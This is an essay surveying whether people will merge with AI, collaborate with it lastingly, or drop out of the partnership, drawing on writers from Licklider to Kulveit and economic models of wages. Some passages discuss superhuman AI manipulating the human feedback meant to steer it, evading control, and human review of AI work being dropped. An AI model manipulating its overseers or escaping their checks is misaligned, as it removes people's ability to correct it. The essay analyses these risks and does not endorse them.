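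Even well-meaning people might use their advantage to control everyone else. Buterin acknowledges this in *My techno-optimism* but thinks the danger is greater with superintelligent AIs that act independently. He also points out that a divide already exists between people who can use ChatGPT and people who can't. That comparison is rather weak, because someone without ChatGPT can get access next year and catch up, whereas a person whose mind had grown a thousandfold might use the lead to stop others from catching up.

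His better answer is that an open-source movement focused on security should lead the development of brain interfaces, so that no company controls the design. Anyone could then inspect the software and build a rival version. But someone would still have to pay for surgery and computing power, and the designs would be available to violent people too.

In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, the philosopher Émile Torres (2026) asks who would own the computers that digital minds run on and who would have the chance to join them. Torres expects "tech oligarchs" to keep the masses out, and cites their gated communities, bunkers and plans to leave for Mars as evidence that they want to separate themselves from everyone else.

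This evidence concerns how some billionaires live, but they made their fortunes by selling phones, software and advertising to as many customers as possible, and a company with a working brain interface might well try to sell it to billions. Torres's question about ownership is harder to answer, and it matters even if everyone can merge. A person who stores her photographs on a company's servers can lose them if she stops paying. If she uploaded her mind to escape domination by AI, she would depend completely on the company that owned the system, which could raise the price of keeping her running, inspect her thoughts or switch her off.

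People who decline to merge would need protection as well. Ball hopes they will be able to opt out for medical, religious or other personal reasons, but he is not sure this will be possible and doubts that markets alone would allow it. If employers came to expect a brain interface as they now expect a phone, someone who refused one could lose her career.

Torres also contrasts Altman's essay with a statement Altman posted on 1 May 2026, which said that OpenAI wanted to build "tools to augment and elevate people", not "entities to replace them". Torres takes this as an attempt to calm people anxious about layoffs, and finds it hard to reconcile with Altman's earlier remarks. In 2016 Altman told the *New Yorker* that he would love to have his brain uploaded to the cloud, and he later signed up with Nectome, a company that hopes to make this possible after death.

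The two positions do not strictly contradict each other, since merging is one way to augment people, but they imply different things about the danger. If AI remained a tool with no goals of its own, there would be no second species to fight, and Altman's argument for merging would lose its main premise. But in 2017 he thought nobody could stop superhuman AI from arriving. OpenAI's intention to build only tools would not bind its competitors, so the original argument could still apply to their systems.

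### A link that works both ways

A device that sends information into the brain could also be used to manipulate its owner. Altman's essay contains some of the best evidence for this worry, though he did not present it as an objection. He wrote that phones already tell people what to do, that social media feeds determine how they feel, and that he had become badly addicted to the internet before he made an effort to resist. All of this happened through screens, which people can put down. An implant would be harder to escape, and its owner might not be able to tell its suggestions from her own thoughts.

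Devices that only read from the brain would be safer in this respect, though not harmless. Ball asks what a search warrant would mean once a company held records of its customers' thoughts, and he wants stronger legal protection for such data. But read-only devices could not pass an AI's ideas to a person any faster than a screen does. Merging to keep up with AI would require a link that carries signals in both directions, which is also the kind that exposes people most.

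Buterin accepts that reading and writing people's minds is dangerous, which is another reason he wants the software to be open. Public inspection could reveal a hidden advertising system or a back door for the police, but it would be less useful against manipulation by the AI itself. Altman pointed out that nobody fully understands how today's recommendation algorithms choose what to show. Reading the code of a much more intelligent system would not necessarily show what it was trying to make someone believe.

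This also weakens Buterin's safety argument, in which human feedback keeps the AI on course. Feedback is a check only if the AI cannot shape it. In his own example, an adult slave talks an eight-year-old owner into signing away control. Connecting their brains would make it even easier for the adult to influence the child.

### When merging would lower the risk

Merging can protect people only if other safeguards keep superhuman AI under control until the technology for merging is ready. If those safeguards can last indefinitely, people can be safe without merging, although they might still want to merge for other reasons. Merging therefore matters most as protection if the safeguards hold for a decade or two and then fail.

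For merging to protect people, those who merged would have to match AIs that had no human part, or have strong enough defences against them. Enough people would need access to keep a small group from ruling the rest, and no owner of the technology could have the power to switch merged people off. These political and technical conditions are difficult to meet, but they resemble problems that people have faced with other technologies.

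The human part would also have to determine the combined system's goals. This is close to the problem of making a separate AI pursue human goals, and solving that would remove much of the reason to merge. Merging could make the problem easier, because an AI linked directly to people's brains might learn more about their values than it could from their words. But the AI could use the same knowledge to change those values, and those people might sincerely say they were still in charge.

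## The case for lasting collaboration between people and AI

Lasting collaboration spares people the surgery and the questions about identity that come with merging, but it leaves their abilities roughly as they are. Its advocates must therefore explain why people should stay on the team as they fall further behind AI every year. "Man-Computer Symbiosis," J. C. R. Licklider's classic 1960 account of such a partnership, doesn't try to explain this, because Licklider expected the partnership to end.

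### Licklider's temporary partnership

The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, took his model from the fig tree. Only one species of insect pollinates it, and the insect's larva lives and feeds inside the fig, so neither can do without the other. Licklider hoped for a similar dependence between people and computers. He distinguished this from tools that merely extend a person's arm or eye, and from half-automated systems in which people do the jobs that engineers failed to automate, and so help the machine more than it helps them.

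In his division of labour, people would set the goals, form hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They would also deal with rare situations that nobody had programmed the computer to handle. Computers would test the hypotheses against data, run simulations, plot graphs and do the other routine work between decisions.

Licklider based this partly on a study of himself. In the spring and summer of 1957 he tracked his working hours and found that he spent about 85 percent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise the same way, so he spent several hours converting their figures and then a few seconds seeing what they meant. He also noticed, with some embarrassment, that he often chose what to work on by how much clerical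 work it involved.

Licklider recorded only his own work over one spring and summer, which he knew was thin evidence, though many researchers would recognise the pattern. It suggests that a fast assistant could free people for the work that only they can do. It does not show that this work will always be theirs, and Licklider doubted that it would. He was willing to concede that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider allowed five years to develop the partnership, which left fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen might be ten or five hundred. He wrote only that people would set the goals "at least in the early years", even though setting goals looks like the safest human job.

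### Co-improvement

Licklider envisioned people and computers working together on science and military decisions. *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (Weston and Foerster, 2025) proposes a partnership for AI research itself, the activity that is supposed to set off an intelligence explosion. Weston and Foerster both work at FAIR, a research laboratory at Meta.

In co-improvement, people keep working with the AI they build instead of leaving it to improve itself. Researchers and AI choose a problem together, build a test for it, propose methods, run experiments and analyse the failures, which gives them the next problem. Each round is meant to produce a better AI and more knowledgeable researchers. If a language model keeps making mistakes in long proofs, for example, a self-improving system might find a change that raises its score and then start on another problem.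 In co-improvement, the researchers would help decide which mistakes matter and would learn why the change worked.

Weston and Foerster want developers to train AI specifically to collaborate with people on research. They point out that models became much better at programming after laboratories concentrated on it, and they expect collaboration to improve in the same way if somebody builds the tests and training data. They contrast this approach with "AI scientist" projects that try to produce whole papers automatically.

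They argue that co-improvement is both faster and safer. They expect it to be faster because AI cannot yet do the whole job alone, and because people and AI are currently good at different things. Major advances have often combined new data with a new method, as when researchers trained the neural network AlexNet on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs. People found such combinations only after many false starts, and AI could help them find the next one sooner. Work at Meta provides some early support for this. Detailed human direction helped an AI agent there build harder tests, although Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, expect that to change as models improve.

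Others think AI would advance faster autonomously. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that fully autonomous self-improvement could bring the most dramatic gains, perhaps even faster than exponential growth, whereas loops that include people are arguably running already. In a Bloomberg interview, *Thinking Machines’ Murati on AI’s Next Chapter* (2026), Mira Murati called autonomous development "quite a fast way" of advancing AI, though her company, Thinking Machines Lab, also promotes collaboration. These views are compatible with Weston and Foerster's if they apply to different periods. A human partner speeds AI up while it still gets stuck without help, but once it can run the whole cycle alone, waiting for a researcher to read the results slows it down.

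The argument for safety lasts longer because it doesn't require researchers to be better at research than the AI. An autonomous system might pursue a definition of success that leaves out what people need, and people who take part in every round have more chances to notice. AI could also help find its own flaws, such as weaknesses that let users trick a model into ignoring its safety rules. But researchers still have to understand the work well enough to see when it is going wrong, which becomes harder as the AI's abilities exceed theirs. Weston and Foerster hope that AI will teach people as it improves, and they call the abilities people would gain with its help "co-superintelligence". But people can only learn so fast, and Weston and Foerster do not show that teaching could keep up with the AI's progress.

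### "Always" as a goal

Weston and Foerster envision a world in which people are "always a necessary, but maximally augmented, part" of economic, scientific and all other decisions. They also expect AI to eventually far surpass people on every task metric. If co-improvement succeeds, they expect it to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself. By then, people would no longer be necessary for doing the work well.

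People could still be necessary even when they add no expertise. The law requires an owner's signature on the sale of her house because the house is hers, even if the estate agent knows far better what it is worth.

If AI surpasses people at everything, lasting collaboration would have to be something like a goal that people choose and then uphold. Weston and Foerster treat it as one when they urge AI researchers to embrace and implement their vision. The argument for speed gives this goal no lasting support, so anyone who wants people to stay involved for good needs a reason to accept slower progress.

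### An intelligence explosion made of many minds

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the usual picture of the singularity, in which one machine improves itself until it is far more intelligent than everyone else, is almost certainly wrong. In their view, earlier jumps in intelligence came from new forms of society rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence rose with group size. Language let each generation build on what the last one knew. Writing, law and bureaucracy then let people coordinate over longer periods than any one person could manage. In their example, a Sumerian scribe kept grain accounts without understanding their effect on the wider economy, and the accounting system was more intelligent than he was.

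Evans and his co-authors expect the next jump to follow the same pattern. Language models learn from the accumulated writing of human societies, and people already work with them in changing groups. One person may direct many AI agents, or one AI may serve many people. They call these mixed teams centaurs, a term from chess for a person playing with a computer. An agent with a hard problem can also copy itself, give each copy part of the task and combine the results. Eventually eight billion people might interact with trillions of agents, and intelligence would grow like a city.

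Such a society would need institutions. Developers now shape a model's behaviour largely through human feedback on its answers. Evans and colleagues compare this to a parent correcting a child and doubt that it can work for billions of agents. They would rather rely on roles and rules. A court can keep working when the people in it change because the judge, lawyers and jury each have a defined job. Similarly, a labour department could use one AI to check whether a company's hiring AI discriminates, and the courts could use another to check the government's own systems.

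### The experiment on reasoning models

Part of the case comes from an experiment in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026), by Kim, Lai and colleagues, including Evans and Agüera y Arcas. They gave 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two reasoning models trained to write out long workings before they answer. They compared each with a related model that lacked this training. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the workings and marked passages that resembled a conversation, such as those that posed a question and answered it or set two views against each other.

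Such passages were much more common in the reasoning models, even after the team controlled for text length. Questions and answers appeared about 35 percentage points more often in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and changes of viewpoint about 21 points more often. For QwQ-32B, the differences were 46 and 38 points. On one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1's text contained repeated objections to its earlier steps, while the comparison model's continued to a wrong answer without any.

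This could have been a mere habit of style, so the team tried to change it directly. They took a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1 and found a pattern of internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!". They then strengthened that pattern while the model solved Countdown puzzles, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, the player can make 32 as follows:

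(30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 32

Accuracy on 1,024 puzzles rose from 27.1 to 54.8 percent. When the team suppressed the pattern instead, accuracy fell to 23.8 percent. In another test, the team rewarded small models during training only for correct answers in the right format, and conversational passages still became more frequent. Models that had first practised on dialogues improved faster than those that had practised on monologues, especially early in training.

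The doubled accuracy is good evidence that something about the conversational style helps, but "society" may not be the right name for it. The same change made the model check its work far more often, and a person solving a puzzle alone may also check their work. The team estimates that checking and similar habits explain only about a fifth of the gain, but that figure comes from a statistical model of how the effects are connected, not from an experiment that separated them. Evans and colleagues write that the conversational structure causally accounts for reasoning models' advantage on hard problems. That goes too far, since the team manipulated the pattern in only one small model, on one kind of arithmetic puzzle.

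Even if reasoning is entirely social, the society need not include people. No people took part in DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. If argument improves reasoning, developers can have a model argue with itself, with copies of itself or with a competitor's model. Evans and colleagues insist that humans "remain in the loop", yet they expect most of the minds in the next intelligence explosion to be non-biological. They want to keep people involved because they think no concentration of intelligence, human or artificial, should regulate itself. This is a good argument for dividing power, but different AIs could divide it among themselves, as they partly do in the hiring example.

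The historical pattern seems more encouraging, because the members usually survived. Single cells, for example, did not die out when animals evolved. In Imagining the Digital Future's *The Ultimate Team-Up*, a 2026 collection of expert essays, the futurist John Smart argues that older networks persist when new ones form on top of them and only their power relations change. But people could survive in a society of AIs without being partners in it, much as a cell in a dog's leg has no say in where the dog goes. Sometimes the members also lose their old roles, as Sumerian scribes did in accounting.

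### Tools that need their users

How long people remain useful also depends on what engineers build. In *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025), the economist David Autor and James Manyika of Google distinguish automation tools from collaboration tools. An automation tool, such as a dishwasher, works without oversight and makes the user's skill unnecessary. A collaboration tool, such as a stethoscope, multiplies the user's skill and is little help to someone who has none. One product can do both, as when a modern car changes gear by itself but only warns the driver about traffic in the blind spot.

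Problems arise when a tool automates almost the whole job and a person has to take over when it fails. In June 2009, the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 froze over on the way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot switched off, as designed, and left the flying to pilots who had little recent practice in doing it by hand. They put a working aircraft into a stall amid at least nineteen warning messages and never recovered.

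Autor and Manyika contrast the autopilot with the head-up display, a transparent screen that shows speed and direction in the pilot's line of sight while she flies. If the display fails during a landing, her hands are already on the controls. Airlines have found that pilots landing with these displays damage fewer tails and burst fewer tyres than automatic landing systems do.

Autor and Manyika argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, whereas a collaboration tool can be useful despite many faults because a skilled user makes up for them. When General Motors opened a heavily automated factory in 1984, the robots fitted Buick bumpers to Cadillacs and spray-painted each other, and the company closed it in 1992. Where machines cannot yet do the whole job, Autor and Manyika want AI designers to strengthen human experts instead of trying to replace them.

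This argument is persuasive for as long as the machines fall short, and Autor and Manyika claim no more than that. They write that collaboration is not inherently better than automation, since nobody wants to operate an office lift by hand, and they accept that AI may eventually do better alone at some medical tasks. In 2025 they thought that AI would not be ready to take over from experts for most of the next decade. Like Licklider, they argue for a long partnership, which is easier to defend than a permanent one.

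### What could make the partnership permanent

People might remain partners with AI forever because they add skill, because they give the partnership its purposes and legitimacy, or because they make rules that require their participation. Advocates often combine these reasons, but an AI that was better at every task would affect each one differently.

Skill is the least secure basis for lasting collaboration. If AI were better than people at every part of the work, people might still catch errors it missed, or save it time by taking the jobs where they were least far behind. Whether they did would be an empirical question, and the answer could change with the next model.

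Thinking Machines Lab makes a stronger version of this argument, based more on knowledge than on ability. Its 2026 statement of aims, *The Future Worth Building Is Human*, borrows the economist Friedrich Hayek's argument against central planning. A shopkeeper who rearranges her shelves uses knowledge she picks up day to day and could never fully write down. A distant planner lacks that knowledge however intelligent he is, and so does a distant AI. The company concedes that chess and mathematics are different, because the goal is easy to state and no information is hidden. The case for people could still fail, because Hayek's argument favours whoever is on the spot, and that could be an AI. An AI that ran the shop itself, watched the customers and tried out new displays would acquire local knowledge of its own.

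Thinking Machines' *Interaction Models*, also from 2026, argues that people stop taking part "because the interface has no room for them", even where they are still needed. Most chatbots take in nothing new while they compose an answer. The company's model processes sound, video and text in slices of a fifth of a second, so a user can interrupt or correct it as it works. In tests the company published, the model took 0.40 seconds to reply in conversation, against 0.57 for the fastest competitor. Such an interface could keep people useful for longer, but the tests measured the model's timing and answers, not what a person added to the result.

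A stronger argument for lasting collaboration is that people are needed to choose goals and to make decisions legitimate. Suppose an AI can plan a hospital or a school better than any architect, and a town can afford only one of them. Which to build depends on what the residents want and who has the right to decide, and skill in planning can't settle either question. Even if the AI could predict the result of a vote exactly, the residents would still have reason to hold it, because a prediction wouldn't give the decision the authority that a vote would.

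But this argument supports a smaller role for people than Weston and Foerster want. The residents could vote for the hospital and leave everything else to the AI, much as a taxi passenger chooses only the destination. Thinking Machines replies that setting goals is a continuous process, and people do often discover what they want only when they see a plan. The residents might see the drawings and realise they care more about a garden for patients than about a larger car park. They would then need to take part several times, though still not in every decision.

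Legitimacy may also be hard to defend once people no longer contribute skill. Thinking Machines warns that governments and companies now depend on people's work, and that a power that doesn't need people has less incentive to care about them. If a town no longer needed its residents' labour or taxes, they would have less power to insist on a vote, even though their moral claim to one would be unchanged.

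A rule that reserves a role for people can last however good AI becomes, as long as people keep enforcing it. Chess tournaments forbid players to consult computers, and they still flourish even though programs have long been stronger than the world champion. Spectators lose nothing because of the rule, since they come to watch people play. In medicine or business, requiring human involvement would lead to worse results once AI did better on its own.

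Microsoft would put human control ahead of maximum capability, according to Albergotti (2025), in *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*. Suleyman (2025), the head of its AI division, wrote in *Toward Humanist Superintelligence* that its AI "must forever remain unequivocally subordinate to humanity". He proposes superintelligence for particular domains instead of one system that improves without limit. This might make control easier, since a system that is superhuman at diagnosis need not be good at evading human control. His plan is permanent, but it is hardly a partnership, since he said in Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) that he wanted AI "subservient to humans".

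A company's promise is a weak rule because the company can withdraw it. In January 2026 a new laboratory called humans& raised $480 million for technology centred on people (Johnivan, 2026, *This $4.4B AI Startup, Backed by Jeff Bezos, Focuses on Human Workers*). Investors evidently expect a market for AI that works with people, but their investment does not oblige customers to keep their staff if full automation later becomes cheaper. To survive that economic pressure, a rule would probably have to be a law that applied to every competitor.

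The law would also have to keep people competent. A doctor who must approve every AI diagnosis but has not made one herself for ten years is much like the pilots of Flight 447. She might not recognise a case in which she ought to refuse. The law would have to require her to diagnose patients regularly without the AI, and some of those patients would get a worse diagnosis than the AI could have given them.

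## The case that people will drop out of the partnership

Licklider expected people and computers to stay partners only until machines could do the thinking alone. The partnership could end without anyone deciding to exclude people. As AI gets faster, waiting for a person takes up a growing share of the time each job takes, and those who stop waiting gain an advantage over their competitors.

### The person becomes the slow part

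Suppose a report takes ten hours to produce. Research and writing take nine, and a person spends one checking the result. If an AI learns to do the nine hours' work 100 times faster, that work takes about five minutes. The whole job now takes 1.09 hours, and the check makes up 92 percent of it. An even faster AI would hardly help, because the job would still take at least the hour needed for the check. Dropping the check would make the job about twelve times faster (1.09 ÷ 0.09).

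When people did everything, skipping the check would have saved only a tenth of the time. As the AI improves, the check takes up a larger share of the time, so people are more tempted to skip it, even if it is as useful as ever. Hiring more reviewers would shorten the queue, but each report would still take someone an hour to check, and every extra report would add to the wage bill.

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told engineers to double their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average number of pull requests, the batches of code changes that a developer submits for approval, rose from 21.2 a month per active developer in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90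 percent of pull requests as written by AI.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The company handled the extra reviewing mostly with AI. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent. People also looked less closely. The share with a comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent, and late in the study the company began approving some changes automatically.

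People looked at more than twice as many pull requests as before, but three times as much code was coming in and human review could not keep up. The company chose to do without some human review rather than slow down. It did not obviously suffer, since developers reversed no larger a share of changes than before. That is weak evidence that the lost reviews were unnecessary, because some defects take years to surface and reversals don't measure how hard the code has become to maintain. He and colleagues also treat the productivity gain as an upper bound, since the company put no limit on its developers' AI use and much of its code was new.

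Science may be heading the same way. Kostakos (2026), in *Ignore the Writing*, points out that one author can now generate more plausible-looking papers in a weekend than a conference committee can read in a reviewing cycle. He expects AI to end up both writing and reviewing papers. But replacing human reviewers with AI would make reviews faster at the expense of many useful criticisms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study in which 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals, found that a panel of three AI reviewers raised only about 46 percent of a human panel's specific criticisms. The AI reviewers also repeated one another far more often than the human reviewers did.

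### Mollick and the end of co-intelligence

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, did much to popularise the idea of AI as a partner with his 2024 book *Co-Intelligence*. It described people working back and forth with a chatbot, correcting it and adding what they knew. In a later essay, *On Working with Wizards*, he wrote that people were moving "from partners to audience". Mollick (2026), in *Co-Existence and the End of Co-Intelligence*, goes further, noting that AI companies always aimed for autonomous systems that outperform people at most valuable work, rather than co-intelligence. Since late 2025, he adds, they have had agents that can write software largely on their own.

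His own work shows how uneven the change is. He drafted every chapter of his new book himself, partly because he finds AI's long-form writing dull and partly because readers want to know what he thinks. AI models gave him feedback and checked his facts. An AI agent built most of the book's website in minutes. He also wanted a page, read only by AIs, that would persuade them to recommend the book to their users. AI did most of the writing for that page, and an agent tested drafts on dozens of models and produced the final version.

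Mollick sees "a lot of room for humans" and thinks they will have to keep renegotiating when to refuse AI's help and when to hand work over to it completely. But he is in an unusually strong position as a well-known author, because his readers pay for his opinion in particular. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, an essay on the economics of AI, questions whether most workers have the hard-to-replace knowledge that makes a person valuable alongside an AI.

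### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend the argument from single jobs to whole societies. They think economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well mainly because these systems cannot run without people. Voting and boycotts also help, but they work partly because people can withhold their labour. If AI can replace people in most roles, that protection weakens in all three systems at once.

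Wages have made up about 60 percent of American output for over a century, and consumer spending accounts for about 70 percent. Workers spend their wages, so businesses have to make things that people want. If one company lets AI choose its suppliers and investments while a rival waits for managers to approve everything, the company that delegates reacts faster and takes the rival's customers, so the rival has to delegate as well. Buterin made the same point about societies that insist on human command. As AI takes over the work, less money reaches workers, and businesses have less reason to produce what workers need.

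People might stay comfortable through investments or government payments while their influence shrank. In a worse case, AI-run businesses would outbid them for land and energy until they could not afford necessities. The decline could begin before AI was ready to replace them. If students expect AI to replace radiologists, fewer will enter the field, and hospitals will have fewer people who could do the work or check it.

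Culture has so far depended on people to carry it. A belief that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them, which limited how harmful a lasting belief could be. AI can now write stories and arguments, choose which ones people see, and keep lonely people company. If AIs also pass ideas to one another, an idea could spread without benefiting its human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example. In 2023 Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody, manipulative persona called Sydney. News stories and online posts about Sydney ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

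The state also needs people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which has given rulers a reason to educate them and grant them rights. Governments that live on oil revenue depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies could become similarly unresponsive. If it also automated its police and army, it would have no human officers or soldiers who could refuse to fire on a crowd. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and for drafting them.

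Even a healthy state might not be able to repair a failing economy. If it taxed AI companies and paid everyone an income, for instance, people would depend for their living on a government that no longer depended on them, and the companies could use their profits to lobby for lower payments. People as a whole could lose control in this way even if no AI sought power and every system did exactly what its owner asked.

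*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, objects that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. The assumption matters because a slow decline gives people time to notice and resist. Voters who lost their jobs might elect a government that restricted AI, well before automated police could stop them from protesting. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the pressure on each institution weakens the others, but they do not show that this pressure would always overcome resistance.

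Retired people are a partial counterexample. They do little paid work, yet many democracies spend heavily on their pensions and healthcare because they vote and because younger people expect to grow old. People can therefore keep political power after they stop being economically useful. It is less certain that they would keep it if nearly everyone relied on such support and no working majority paid for it.

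Some people accept such a future, including the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who helped develop the neural networks behind modern AI. He has said for years that people are not the crown of creation and that their civilisation is a step towards something more complex. He expects AIs to spread into space, where most of the resources are, and to lose interest in people. That might leave people free to live as they liked, as long as the AIs did not also want the Earth's land and energy. His view is mainly a judgement about whether human importance matters, and someone who shared his forecast could still think the outcome a terrible loss.

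### Why a weaker worker can still have a job

Economists have a well-known reason for doubting that people would have nothing to do. Comparative advantage is the principle that a party worse at everything can still gain by doing what it is least bad at. Suppose an AI and a person can do the following in an hour:

| Work | AI | Person |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit designs | 100 | 1 |
| Hour-long care visits | 10 | 1 |

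The AI and the person each work ten hours, and ten patients need a visit. If the AI does all the visits, it spends one hour on them and produces 900 designs in the other nine. If the person does the visits, the AI can spend all ten hours on design and produce 1,000. She is ten times slower than the AI at care and a hundred times slower at design, yet doing the visits adds 100 designs to the total, while designing circuits herself would add only ten.

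Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, used this principle to argue that people could keep good jobs even if AI became better at all of them. In his example, a certain amount of computing power produces $1,000 of value when used as a doctor for an hour, while a human doctor produces $200. The same computing power could produce $2,000 as an electrical engineer. Using it as a doctor would give up $1,000, so it makes sense to leave the appointment to the person. Smith adds that a society made extremely rich by AI might happily pay $2,000 for a doctor's appointment.

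### The ceiling on wages

Comparative advantage determines who does which job but does not guarantee that the job pays enough to live on. In the table, ten hours of the person's care work save one hour of the AI's time. If an employer can rent the AI for $1 an hour, those ten hours are worth at most $1 to him, and he will pay her no more than $0.10 an hour. In general,

w ≤ p/k

where w is the person's hourly wage, p is the price of an AI-hour and k is the number of hours of her work that the AI can do in that time.

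A human carer can earn more if computing is scarce. If other companies would pay $1,000 an hour for the AI to design circuits, the most she can charge rises to $100 an hour, although neither she nor the AI has become any better at care. She can also earn more if patients want a human carer, because a visit from the AI is then a different product.

Smith acknowledges that his case depends on this scarcity. He points out that horses had a comparative advantage in pulling things, but they needed stables and human attention, which owners could use more profitably once they had motor vehicles. In his 2026 repost, he calls such scarcity one reason people might keep good jobs, arguing that comparative advantage will protect those jobs if something limits the total amount of AI without also limiting people. He now uses the argument to support restricting data centres so that enough land and energy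 remain for human use.

Some of Smith's critics expected computing to become so cheap that scarcity would disappear. Smith answered that a richer society would find ever more valuable uses for AI, which would keep AI time expensive. But if an AI-hour earned far more than it cost to supply, companies would build more computers until the price fell. Smith doubts that they could build them fast enough, because the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Yet computing became much cheaper for decades while factory costs were rising, so rising factory costs do not guarantee that AI will stay expensive.

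### Will wages fall below subsistence?

The researcher Matthew Barnett rejected the reassuring use of comparative advantage in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025). He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as technology that can replace human workers at every task, and starts from a standard model of an economy:

Y = AL^aK^b

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour and K is capital such as factories and roads. In a competitive market the wage equals the output that one more worker adds:

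w = aAL^(a−1)K^b

An AI that can do any job counts as extra labour. For illustration, suppose labour's share of output is a = 0.6 and capital's is b = 0.3, with the remaining 0.1 going to land, whose supply is fixed. If AI increases labour tenfold and nothing else changes, wages fall by 60 percent. If capital also grows tenfold, wages fall by only 21 percent, and a 26 percent improvement in technology would offset that fall.

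Barnett therefore thinks wages might rise for years after AGI, while technology improves quickly. He expects them to fall in the long run, because technology must eventually approach physical limits while land and energy stay scarce. In an economy of people, starvation sets a floor on wages by reducing the number of workers when pay drops below subsistence. AI workers would remove that floor if running them cost less than feeding a person. He guesses that the chance of wages falling below subsistence is about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. The model supports his prediction that wages will eventually fall better than it supports those numbers.

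Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, agrees that AI puts a ceiling on wages but is more optimistic about their level. In his model, a person earns at most the value of the computing power needed to replicate her work, but total wages end up at least as high as before AGI. Workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so if they don't, they must be earning at least as much outside it.

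The two disagree mainly about land and energy. Workers in Restrepo's zone would still need fields and electricity, and AI companies might outbid them for both. Restrepo concedes that his argument then fails if only wages are counted. He thinks AI would help expand the supply of such resources, and that if it did not, their owners would gain from the higher prices. That would help a farmer who owns her fields but not a worker who rents a flat.

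Even on Restrepo's hopeful assumptions, people stop being necessary partners. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as energy production and science, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance. If people alone did some of the bottleneck work, they would limit growth, so AI eventually takes on all of it. People might keep some of the supplementary work, but growth would not depend on them. Their share of total income would approach zero as computing expanded, even if each person earned more than today. Although today's economy would collapse if half of all people stopped working, the economy in Restrepo's model would be barely affected.

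In *Discussion*, a published reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are less sure that workers would gain. They warn that the owners of AI could gain enough political power to change how income is shared, so that workers no longer earned what they added. They also expect automation to be slow, because people may still be cheaper for tasks that AI can do. One analysis of jobs that computer vision could already do estimated that people would remain cheaper at many of them for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

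In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to lower wages but raise living standards, because people also receive income from other sources, such as investments. Their company, Mechanize, aims to automate work, so they have an interest in predicting a good outcome. People who own nothing would also have little of this other income unless governments redistributed the gains.

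Forecasts for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme 2030 scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32 percent higher, and wages in cognitive occupations are 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they would have otherwise. A person could still regard AI as a partner under those conditions.

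### What it would cost to keep people in

If people no longer add skill, they can stay because customers want them or because the law requires them. Neither is free.

Sport will probably keep its human players, as chess has. Thompson and colleagues point out that human struggle is part of what spectators value. *What remains scarce after AGI* (2026), an interview with the economists Alex Imas and Phil Trammell, considers a "relational sector" of jobs in which dealing with a person is part of the service. But there might not be many of these jobs. People still keep horses for pleasure, as *On comparative advantage and AGI* observes, but there are far fewer than before the car.

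The preference may also weaken when the stakes are high. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a much better AI doctor because it lacked the human touch. Most parents probably would not, though they might want a nurse in the room. The nurse would still have a job, but no human would take part in the diagnosis.

A legal requirement would cover work for which customers have no such preference. In the example of the report, having a person check every one would take twelve times as long as leaving the job to AI. Checking one report in ten at random would cut the average time from 1.09 hours to 0.19, but a serious error could go unnoticed in any of the other nine. A sensible law might therefore require a person's approval only for actions that are hard to reverse, such as demolishing a building or launching a weapon.

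Reserving whole occupations would cost more. If the law kept care work for people at $20 an hour when an AI could do the same work for $0.10, patients or taxpayers would pay an extra $19.90 for every hour. A rich society could afford that, especially if patients liked having a person with them. Limiting data centres would instead raise the price of everything AI does, including medical research. If a limit raised the price of an AI-hour from $1 to $100, the most a carer could earn in competition with AI would rise from $0.10 to $10 an hour.

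Such rules are easier to maintain for local services than for anything that crosses borders. A foreign company cannot easily undercut a carer who visits patients at home, but it can sell cheaper software written without human review. Armies face the strongest pressure, since a country that waits for human approval might lose to one that doesn't. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns. This would probably waste less than reserving jobs, but people would receive an income without taking part in the work.

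### Telling a stage from a lasting arrangement

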